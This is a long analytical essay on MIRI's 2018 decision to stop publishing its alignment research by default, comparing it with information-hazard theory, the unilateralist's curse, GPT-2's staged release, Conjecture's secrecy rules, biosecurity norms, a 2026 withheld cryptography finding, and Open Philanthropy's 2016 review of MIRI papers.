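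This stems from a disagreement about how science advances. Soares thought that confusions usually clear up first in small communities, and that the clearer ideas then spread quickly. Beren thought progress in almost every field is widely distributed. He argued that Einstein, a patent clerk far from the centre of physics, could have discovered nothing if professors at a few elite universities had kept all their theoretical work to themselves. That's probably true, but Einstein started from finished theories such as Maxwell's, so the example doesn't show that unfinished notes are useful. Beren's other example, which is closer to MIRI's situation, is AlexNet, a neural network that showed in 2012 how well deep learning could recognise images. If the experts of that year had kept every later advance among themselves, almost everyone who has since contributed would have been unable to enter the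 field. The comparison is imperfect because newcomers to machine learning can test an idea by running it, which is usually impossible in MIRI's kind of theory.

It may also seem odd that a result could be too confused to help a friendly reader and still be dangerous in the hands of a capabilities researcher. The better answer is that many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so a published idea is more likely to be used to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Soares could also say that the danger lies years in the future, but a friendly reader could use those years as well. Beren starts from the same difference in numbers but concludes that a small field already learning more slowly than its rival shouldn't make its own work harder to find.

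### 4. Waiting keeps options open

Soares expected that MIRI would be better able to judge its results later. It could then decide which ones to develop further, to help protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. It could also decide whether to tell the general public, other closed research groups, or only groups strongly committed to security and the common good. This reasoning relies on a premise he left implicit, that a group can still publish a withheld result later but can't take back one it has published.

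Withholding is easier to reverse than publishing, but it isn't fully reversible. Soares acknowledged that the later MIRI released something, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. The people who understand an unpublished idea may also leave or forget the details. Beren had seen people keep research private until it lost all relevance, when others could have built on it.

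Nobody learns anything by waiting, either, unless someone investigates the idea. MIRI was still working on its own ideas, so it would presumably have learned where some of them led. Beren thought this was unusual. In his experience, alignment researchers often had neither the desire nor the ability to test their supposedly hazardous ideas, partly because others looked down on the capabilities work this required. Machine learning researchers are also the people best placed to judge whether an idea would speed up their field, but they are the people MIRI was most reluctant to tell.

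Kwa suggested that his own team do the reverse, working in public until it started producing impressive results and then going private. He thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so the team would have time to notice when to switch. Working in public would have given the team early criticism, which it badly needed. The plan would work less well for an insight like probability theory, which doesn't look dangerous until long after publication. Also, once the early steps are public, anyone can take the last one, and a group that has never kept secrets may find it difficult to start. Kwa's suggestion makes more sense for a team that is stuck, as his was, than for one with good reason to expect sudden progress.

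### 5. Time is short

Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. He also wrote that releases might need very long delays. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the haste was for research. He thought alignment was probably a serial problem, in which some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. If so, the priority was for a small group to get through the sequence quickly, and explaining half-finished ideas would slow it down.

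The schedule is harder to defend. Soares said it was very hard to know what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later. Suppose, for illustration, that smarter-than-human AI is ten years away, and that MIRI takes five years to finish a theory and waits five more to see where it leads. MIRI would publish the theory just as it stopped being useful. Even without the wait, developers would need time to learn the theory and build something with it.

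Soares also admitted that the worry about capabilities matters less if smarter-than-human AI is close. If deep learning were already on the brink of producing it, MIRI's ideas would be unlikely to influence capabilities research first. Most of their value would then come from applying them directly to deep learning systems, which MIRI was not particularly focused on. But people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares didn't want to commit to a policy that was safe only if there was very little.

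| | If such AI is near | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that a published insight speeds it up | Small, because there is little time for the insight to matter | Larger |
| Need for fast research | Great | Less |
| Cost of waiting years to publish | High, because the result may come too late | Lower |

The best reason for hurrying and the best reason for secrecy come from different forecasts. Someone unsure which forecast is right can reasonably act on both, but then they should also take seriously the possibility that AI arrives soon while useful results are still unpublished. Soares mentioned that late releases have downsides but didn't say how he had weighed this one. The claim that researchers think more freely in private doesn't depend on the forecast, but it supports private conversations more than waiting years to publish the results.

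### A release decision with illustrative numbers

Some made-up figures show how much depends on the chance of harm. Suppose that publishing a result would bring a benefit of 10 and that there is some chance $p$ that it would also do harm of 500, in the same units. Publishing is worthwhile if

$$10 > 500p.$$

At a 1% chance of harm, the expected harm is 5, so MIRI should publish. At 3% it is 15, so MIRI should withhold. The two options are equally good at 2%. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 3%, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a given insight might make possible.

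A group that doesn't estimate the chance of harm still acts as if it were usually above 2% when it withholds by default, or below 2% when it publishes by default. MIRI's rule, under which someone normally had to point to a specific safety benefit before publishing, at least directs attention to the benefit, which is easier to judge than the chance of harm. If the benefit were 100 instead of 10, MIRI should publish unless the chance of harm was above 20%.

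Independent discovery changes the threshold only if one of the two uses is more likely than the other to be discovered without MIRI's help. Suppose there is an even chance that someone else will soon publish the same result. MIRI's paper then makes a difference only half the time, so the benefit falls to 5, the harm falls to 250, and the threshold stays at 2%. But Beren thought capabilities researchers were much better than alignment researchers at finding whatever there is to find. If that halves the harm but leaves the benefit at 10, the threshold rises to 4%, and MIRI should publish at 3% after all.

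The case for withholding is stronger when MIRI has the option to wait. Suppose waiting a year reduces the benefit from 10 to 8 but lets MIRI learn for certain whether the result is harmful. If the chance of harm is 3%, waiting is worth 97% of 8, or about 7.8, while publishing at once is worth $10 - 15 = -5$. Waiting is better even at 1%, by about 7.9 to 5. MIRI should publish immediately only if the chance of harm is below about 0.4%. But if MIRI learns nothing during the year, waiting at 1% is worth only 3, compared with 5 for publishing at once. The case for delay depends heavily on how much MIRI would learn by waiting.

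Soares seems to have made an informal decision of this kind about the team he mentored. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing his detailed models but thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought full access would more likely than not have helped. If Kwa was right, withholding the models reduced the team's chance of success, and that low chance was Soares's reason for withholding them.

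### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks. He expected recruitment to slow, partly because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out working with people. MIRI would also get less feedback from outsiders, have more difficulty raising money, and no longer speed up other people's research by sharing useful insights as it found them. Keeping research private would have drawbacks of its own, including social ones and extra logistical work.

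MIRI planned to work hard to make up for the policy's harm to recruitment. It ran workshops for computer scientists, and in summer 2018 it took six interns and thirty summer fellows. Soares expected MIRI to suffer most of the other drawbacks in full. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. The policy now seemed workable, he said, because money was less of a constraint and MIRI no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

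The exception was the loss to researchers elsewhere, which didn't worry him much at the time. This is a little surprising given his hurry. In the same post he recommended three other alignment teams, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as highly capable, and if time was short, their speed mattered too. He did call the damage to collaboration with outsiders who shared MIRI's interests "a real cost", but he thought there were few such people and invited them to get in touch or join.

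Soares does not list loss of credibility with academics by name, though some of it might come under lost feedback, harder recruitment or social costs. The loss was foreseeable, since Axios described the policy within a week as a break with computer science's tradition of openness. Soares may have left it out because he thought ideas win respect by being clear. In his view, machine learning scientists began to take the risks of AI seriously only after the main people warning about them had become less confused, because good scientists can tell when someone's concepts don't make sense. If he is right, MIRI could publish little for years and still win academics over later with a finished theory, but without one it would have much less to show them.

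## Information hazards and who decides what to withhold

Under the 2018 policy, MIRI's own staff decided which results were too dangerous to publish. Biologists, cryptographers and developers of language models have faced similar decisions and tried quite different rules. Some theorists have also studied how well-meaning people go wrong, both by publishing and by withholding results.

### What makes information hazardous

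The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which most people in the field use. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued these risks but didn't try to work out how common they are or whether the benefits of information outweigh them. He thought that in many cases people should carry on as though the hazard didn't exist, so even a real information hazard is not automatically a reason for secrecy.

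Several of his categories apply to research. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop into something dangerous without further help. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent idea that is already public. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new abilities that turn out badly, even if no one is hostile.

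MIRI's worry about insights like probability theory combines an idea hazard with a development hazard, which makes it harder to deal with than most information hazards. A biologist can often leave the dangerous details out of a paper and publish the rest, but when the idea itself is the hazard, there may be nothing left to publish. A development hazard also has no obvious culprit to watch for, because ordinary researchers cause the harm by doing their jobs.

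Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard partly answers Beren's complaint that supposedly dangerous ideas had often been in print for years. Bostrom pointed out that someone who wants to do harm has to search through a vast number of options, so an expert who publicises the best ones saves them a lot of work. This argument is more convincing for weapons than for a training method that other researchers have already tried with mixed results. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can backfire, since people may conclude that it is valuable.

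### Embarrassment, trade secrets and misunderstanding

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is broad enough to include the risks of revealing a company's secrets to a rival, causing embarrassment and even spoiling the end of a film. A group that hides a failed experiment to protect its reputation could truthfully say it was managing an information hazard in his sense.

A broad definition of "information hazard" suits a catalogue but doesn't help an outsider decide whether to accept someone's silence. People have much better reason to accept secrecy that protects them from a new virus than secrecy that protects a research group from criticism. It therefore helps to ask whom publication would harm, and how. Publishing the results of a failed project might harm the group's reputation and fundraising, but it would help other researchers avoid the same mistake.

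Trade secrets are more difficult because one fact can be both dangerous and profitable. A cheaper way to train AI models might bring dangerous systems closer, and it would certainly help a company's competitors. If the company uses the method to train and sell larger models, it presumably doesn't think faster progress is bad in itself, although it may believe it is more careful than its rivals.

The fear of being misunderstood is separate from the concern about information hazards, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information and someone who misreads a paper comes away believing something false. The usual remedy is a better explanation, and Bostrom noted that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more. Nate Soares kept meeting people who had misunderstood why MIRI did its research. That doesn't make the papers dangerous, though it may be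 a reason to stop spending time on them.

Embarrassment can still justify some privacy. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. It found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. MIRI's reports from its closed retreats also suggest that people think more freely in private, but the committee study is better evidence. The committee still announces its decisions, though, so the study supports keeping discussions private more than keeping results private.

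### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several scientists know of a discovery that could help people build a weapon or defend against one. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that such disclosures will happen too often even if everyone wants only what is best for the world.

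In their model, each of $N$ people estimates the value of publishing. The true value is $V^*$, and each person's estimate is $V^*$ plus a random error. Everyone publishes if their own estimate is positive. If $V^*$ is in fact negative, there is some probability $p$ that a given person's error is large enough to make publishing look good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

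For example, if five people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a release to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. With twenty people it is about 88%. This happens even if nobody is reckless, because the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who in a large group is likely to be wrong.

The arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. Five researchers who read the same forums and learned about AI risk from the same people will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10% no matter how many there were.

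The unilateralist's curse also depends on how many people can release the result. If MIRI was the only organisation with a finding, there was no curse between organisations, but there was still one inside MIRI, where any member of staff could tell a friend. The curse is most relevant to ideas that several groups are likely to reach at about the same time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A person who wants to publish can ask why nobody else has, and treat the answer as evidence. In one version of their model, when two people could publish, each should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to the typical error itself. The group can also share its reasoning, though this is harder when the information is itself the hazard. Alternatively, it can take a majority vote or let one member decide. Even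 letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publishing, but the group would then depend on that person's judgement.

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss whether it was safe. The moratorium held until a conference the following February, which produced guidelines for restarting the work. The scientists involved all knew what research they were debating, which isn't true of people outside a group that keeps its research private.

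The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a release. At MIRI's closed retreats, for example, ideas could leave only with everyone's active support. Suppose a result is safe and useful, and each of five people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41%. Under a majority vote, at least three people would have to make the same mistake, which has a less than 1% chance of happening.

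A veto may still be sensible if publishing a dangerous result is much worse than withholding a safe one. All five people would have to be wrong before a dangerous result got out, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. Suppose that publishing a dangerous result is 50 times as bad as withholding a safe one. With these made-up figures, a veto beats a majority vote only if nearly half or more of the results under review are dangerous. A group that expects one dangerous result in thirty would do much better with a majority vote.

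Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge a historical objection to their argument, that it isn't clear the world would be better off if people had always deferred to their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse could be real even if it has usefully offset an excess of deference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the historical record more weight. The record is hard to use as evidence for either side because nobody has a list of the secrets that people rightly kept.

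### When the judge gains from silence

The model leaves out self-interest. Everyone in it cares only about the common good, and their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Someone who gains from withholding information will probably overestimate the danger of releasing it, perhaps without noticing.

In the same model, suppose a result is worth publishing, with a value of 1, and the typical error in judging it is also 1. An unbiased judge will wrongly withhold it about 16% of the time. If self-interest lowers the judge's estimate by 1, that rises to 50%. A vote among five unbiased colleagues will be wrong only about 3% of the time, but if all five share the bias, it will be wrong half the time. Voting averages out random errors but can't remove a bias that everyone shares, so correcting it requires people who have nothing to gain from keeping the result secret.

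Bostrom wrote that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that they then come to see publication as a threat to national security. Bostrom also thought scholars would be biased in favour of their own fields, so he suggested that outsiders help decide which kinds of knowledge to pursue.

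A research group can also benefit from not publishing in more ordinary ways. Outsiders can't refute results they haven't seen, and donors may imagine that hidden work is better than it is. This doesn't require bad faith, since people who sincerely fear a danger can also find it comfortable not to face reviewers.

Soares expected nondisclosure to make fundraising harder for MIRI, which is evidence against a purely selfish motive. But MIRI gave no one outside a say in what to withhold, so nobody could check whether its staff were biased towards seeing danger.

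Other researchers have an incentive to publish. University scientists need publications to get jobs, and companies like the publicity from impressive results. A rule that corrects for self-interest therefore has to consider what each decision-maker stands to gain.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It did not explain who would decide what to withhold, or how.

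The first prominent test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It described the model publicly but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

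OpenAI used the time to look for misuse. It gave four outside institutions access to the larger models after lengthy negotiations over legal terms. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily the model's text could mislead people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. OpenAI also watched online forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but little sign that anyone had the skill or plans to carry it out.

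The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous; this evidence fits both explanations. Solaiman and colleagues, many of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledged that skilled groups such as state agencies are hard to observe, so a lack of visible misuse doesn't rule out hidden misuse. Still, outsiders could test the smaller models, judge how quickly the writing improved with size and argue about whether OpenAI was overreacting, while readers of MIRI's announcement had nothing comparable to test.

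The episode also came close to being a case of the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Once one capable group decided to publish, the others' caution made much less difference. Whether publishing was a mistake depends on how dangerous the model was, and the evidence suggests it wasn't very dangerous.

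OpenAI chose its own partners, so it controlled who could criticise the model with full access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", should choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. A board would not prevent leaks, however. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service and before the developer had released the model itself.

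### When publication helps defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Critics replied that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these arguments hold outside computer security.

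One way to assess an information hazard is to compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers most if they can use the information but couldn't have found it themselves, so the most and least capable attackers gain little. The form of publication also matters, because a theoretical insight mostly helps skilled groups, whereas finished code helps people who couldn't have written it.

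How well defenders can respond depends mainly on whether a good defence exists and how quickly it can reach everyone. Software does well on both counts, because a programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and an automatic update can deliver the fix to millions of computers. Other fields do badly. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

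Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these harder cases. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and an attacker can train a system to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

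That conclusion concerns deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of science. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. A publication could slightly harm security and still be worth making.

MIRI feared careless developers more than attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe briefly discuss this kind of harm in an appendix. The best defence against it may be to repair the technology, and researchers can delay publication until they have done so. This suits MIRI's situation fairly well, because it hoped to finish a theory that made AI safe before anyone used the theory to make AI powerful. But delay only helps if the researchers can finish the repair themselves, and MIRI's largest project failed.

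They also disagree with a common argument for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think scientists should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. They make an exception for information that attackers would discover without any publication, since scientists can't prevent that by withholding it. The advice is good if researchers can coordinate, but a group acting alone is still affected by what the others do.

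### Conjecture's written rules

In 2022 the alignment start-up Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards. Its head, Connor Leahy, had earlier decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, and it explicitly excludes "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards". Bostrom's catalogue doesn't make this distinction between danger and embarrassment.

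Every project is classed as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Members of named groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation, may know about a private one. An "appointed infohazard coordinator", initially Leahy, has access to everything and sets each project's level with its leader.

The rules make it easier to make a project secret than to disclose it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy must justify any refusal. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator must agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. The company named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger among the candidates for the outsiders' role, but it was still asking people when it published the policy.

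Conjecture justified secrecy between colleagues with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them will is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture also acknowledged that asking many people about a problem helps a lot, so each extra silo protects the secret but hinders the research.

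The outside reviewers are the biggest improvement on MIRI's policy, because they don't work for Conjecture. But Conjecture would pick them, and those it named were mostly alignment researchers who already worried about the same dangers, so they might catch an employee's mistake without correcting a bias they all shared. They would judge whether publication was safe, but the rules didn't require them to judge the quality of the research. The rules also let a single project member prevent publication, so the most cautious member can decide for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

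Conjecture told employees that if an outsider asked directly, they should say openly that a policy prevented them from answering. But they were usually to avoid implying that there was anything to hide. The company didn't want them to reveal even its interest in certain published methods for training networks faster, because that could create an attention hazard. As a result, an outsider might not know which questions to ask. By default, staff were also supposed to discuss secret and private projects aloud instead of in writing, which would leave a later reviewer with less to examine.

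Outsiders can read and criticise Conjecture's secrecy rules. Conjecture published them partly so that people could hold it to account, and planned to review them every quarter. It also recognised that keeping secrets can isolate people, and considered giving staff some open work alongside their secret work. The text of the rules doesn't show how well they worked in practice.

### Vague norms in biosecurity

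Caution has an obvious basis in biosecurity, which has some of the clearest data hazards. But people in the part of the field connected to effective altruism have complained that the norms are too vague to follow. Senior specialists disagree about what counts as hazardous. Newcomers can't easily learn what to withhold, because explaining why a piece of information is dangerous may mean repeating it, and the experts have little time for private conversations.

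According to these critics, junior researchers respond by saying less than they need to and deferring to senior people whose reasons they don't know. They settle on a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, and neglect other defences that would be safe to discuss. Outsiders find this frustrating too. One sympathetic professor reportedly couldn't see how the community expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss what it was.

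The critics illustrate the harm of withholding information with the example of stockpiling protective equipment. At $500 each, powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, excluding storage, and they last around five years. A government would want to know why it should prepare for a pandemic that bad, and advocates of the stockpile may feel unable to explain, in which case the government must either take their word for it or refuse.

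These are anecdotes from one community, and they don't show how many useful ideas people have kept to themselves. Nor do they show that the caution was wrong, since nobody would see a disaster that secrecy prevented. But one biosecurity grantmaker, who agreed with much of the criticism, said that many obstacles to openness at their own organisation had nothing to do with hazards. Writing things up takes time, and an organisation may worry about public relations or upsetting future donors. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to remove. If a field doesn't distinguish these obstacles from real hazards, people can mistake ordinary reluctance for caution.

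The critics' suggestions include a written manual, a phone line for asking whether something is hazardous and a restricted discussion forum. The manual could not list the hazards it was meant to keep from spreading, but it could explain who decides what to withhold and give harmless examples, as Conjecture did.

### The 2026 cryptography restrictions

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding a much more concrete kind of research. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

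Cryptographers have already designed the main defence. The US standards agency, NIST, has issued standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should resist attacks by quantum computers. According to the companies, the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. But organisations have to replace the old cryptography system by system, which can take years. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a good defence exists but spreads slowly, while a skilled attacker might be able to use a published method at once, which is a strong reason to delay publication.

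Anthropic made a different choice in July 2026, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little for an attacker to gain. Outsiders could also check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this is very easy for a complete attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check.

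Outsiders can't do this for the December findings, and the official descriptions are difficult to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), in a separate notice the same day, described "a significant threat". Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Without knowing which algorithms are involved, system owners can't tell how worried to be.

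There is some indirect evidence that the companies believe what they say. They are doing the considerable work of moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But they also stand to benefit from saying it, because a discovery too dangerous to publish makes a company look both capable and responsible. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models were safe.

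The government isn't a neutral judge either. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit if a weakness stayed secret and unrepaired. In this case, though, it publicly urged people to switch to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses useless to everyone, including the NSA. The consultation also reduced the unilateralist's curse, since neither company was deciding alone, but it can't bind a laboratory in another country that makes the same discovery.

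The government apparently wanted to go further. According to an Axios report that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Axios could not establish whether all the companies paused.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain and other people are less likely to know about them. She also doubts that a few companies or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded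 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in concluding that the world needs more cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Her second point counts against permanent secrecy as well as against a pause. If others will eventually find the same weaknesses, withholding them only delays their discovery. The delay is still very useful when people can use it to replace what is broken. Goldwasser also wants the companies and security agencies to coordinate with the cryptographic research community. The joint statement describes close work with the government but mentions no review by independent cryptographers.

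The companies have not said when they will publish, but they have named the remedy, which is for organisations to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Once that is done, the main reason for secrecy will be gone, although someone could still decrypt old messages they had recorded. MIRI never identified a comparable point at which its withheld ideas would become safe, and it is hard to see what that point would be for the kind of idea hazard it feared.

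## What outside reviewers and funders could see before and after 2018

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned the fullest outside examination that MIRI's research ever received, and then gave MIRI $500,000. In 2020 it gave MIRI fifteen times as much and explained the grant in two short paragraphs. Open Philanthropy had already begun to write less about its grants, for reasons of its own, so the shorter explanation can't simply be attributed to the nondisclosure policy that MIRI adopted between the two grants.

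### The 2016 review

MIRI put forward five results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the foundation wanted to know whether another hire was likely to do valuable work. The foundation also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. Four of the results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to prove or disprove. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

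The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The eight outside academics were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. According to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Open Philanthropy wanted the academics to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and how hard they were to get. It asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey spent most of his roughly 100 hours on the agenda's relevance to safety. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

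Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially faster. The comparison covers only the work under review, not everything MIRI had done.

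The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems in the Agent Foundations agenda was crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI with deep learning within twenty years. Some still thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the problem more deeply than the others. He had also written a paper with MIRI researchers, which could have given him a better understanding of the work, a bias towards it, or both.

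### What reviewers did with a finished paper

Open Philanthropy published the academics' reviews of the three finished papers without the academics' names, along with reviews by the advisers who agreed to publication. The reviews are useful because they contain specific objections that other people can check.

The most favourable review was of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The paper considers a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will have to do the same for its successor, so the program needs to reason about a system that reasons much as it does. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust everything its logic proves. Fallenstein and Kumar got round this by giving each version a slightly stronger assumption than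 its successor needs. They also wrote software that produces the required proofs automatically.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an academic who reviewed one of the papers estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that the authors hadn't yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. A reader could learn from this review that the work was difficult and what it lacked.

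Another reviewer found gaps in a proof from a paper about learning to make predictions when outcomes may take any length of time to arrive. One step used a probability bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance, but the number in the proof depended on chance. The reviewer said that the results could not be established as the paper stood, but suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. After the review, he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, posted clarifications.

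The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a standard forecasting method that gives more weight to whichever predictors have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to show how this method fails. The reviewer seems to have missed this, and anyone with the paper can check the example and judge for themselves. Outsiders could not look for gaps in the proofs that MIRI later withheld, or learn from MIRI where their objections were mistaken.

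The reviews were less useful for deciding whether the work mattered. The delayed-outcomes paper and a paper on "inductive coherence" each gave a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. One method learned from statistical patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in $\pi$. The other respected logical relationships, for example by never giving two mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. Soares thought neither paper was very compelling on its own. He was interested because the simple ways of achieving the two goals didn't fit together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. He had counted the papers as a single result, but Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately.

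### MIRI's advance predictions

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict how the reviewers would respond. Soares warned that he hadn't thought hard about his percentages. His predictions for the outside academics were as follows.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the academics thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was excited by it |
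| Learning with delayed outcomes | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proof; the other thought it added very little |
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed views, counting the advisers |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |

Soares predicted the reviews fairly well, although he was too pessimistic about the paper the reviewers liked most. He had also suggested a paper on a game theory problem and gave it a more than 40% chance of being received well, but it was not one of the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

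MIRI also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time to talk enough with its staff. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave another reason in an email before the review. He expected any technique usable in a real AI system to have a very simple core, which reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have invented themselves. He thought a MIRI solution that looked hard was a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

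This view of research is coherent, and many good ideas do look obvious afterwards. But a group with nothing valuable to offer would also expect unimpressed reviewers, so MIRI's correct prediction is little evidence that its research was good. The prediction does make the poor reception weaker evidence against MIRI than it might seem.

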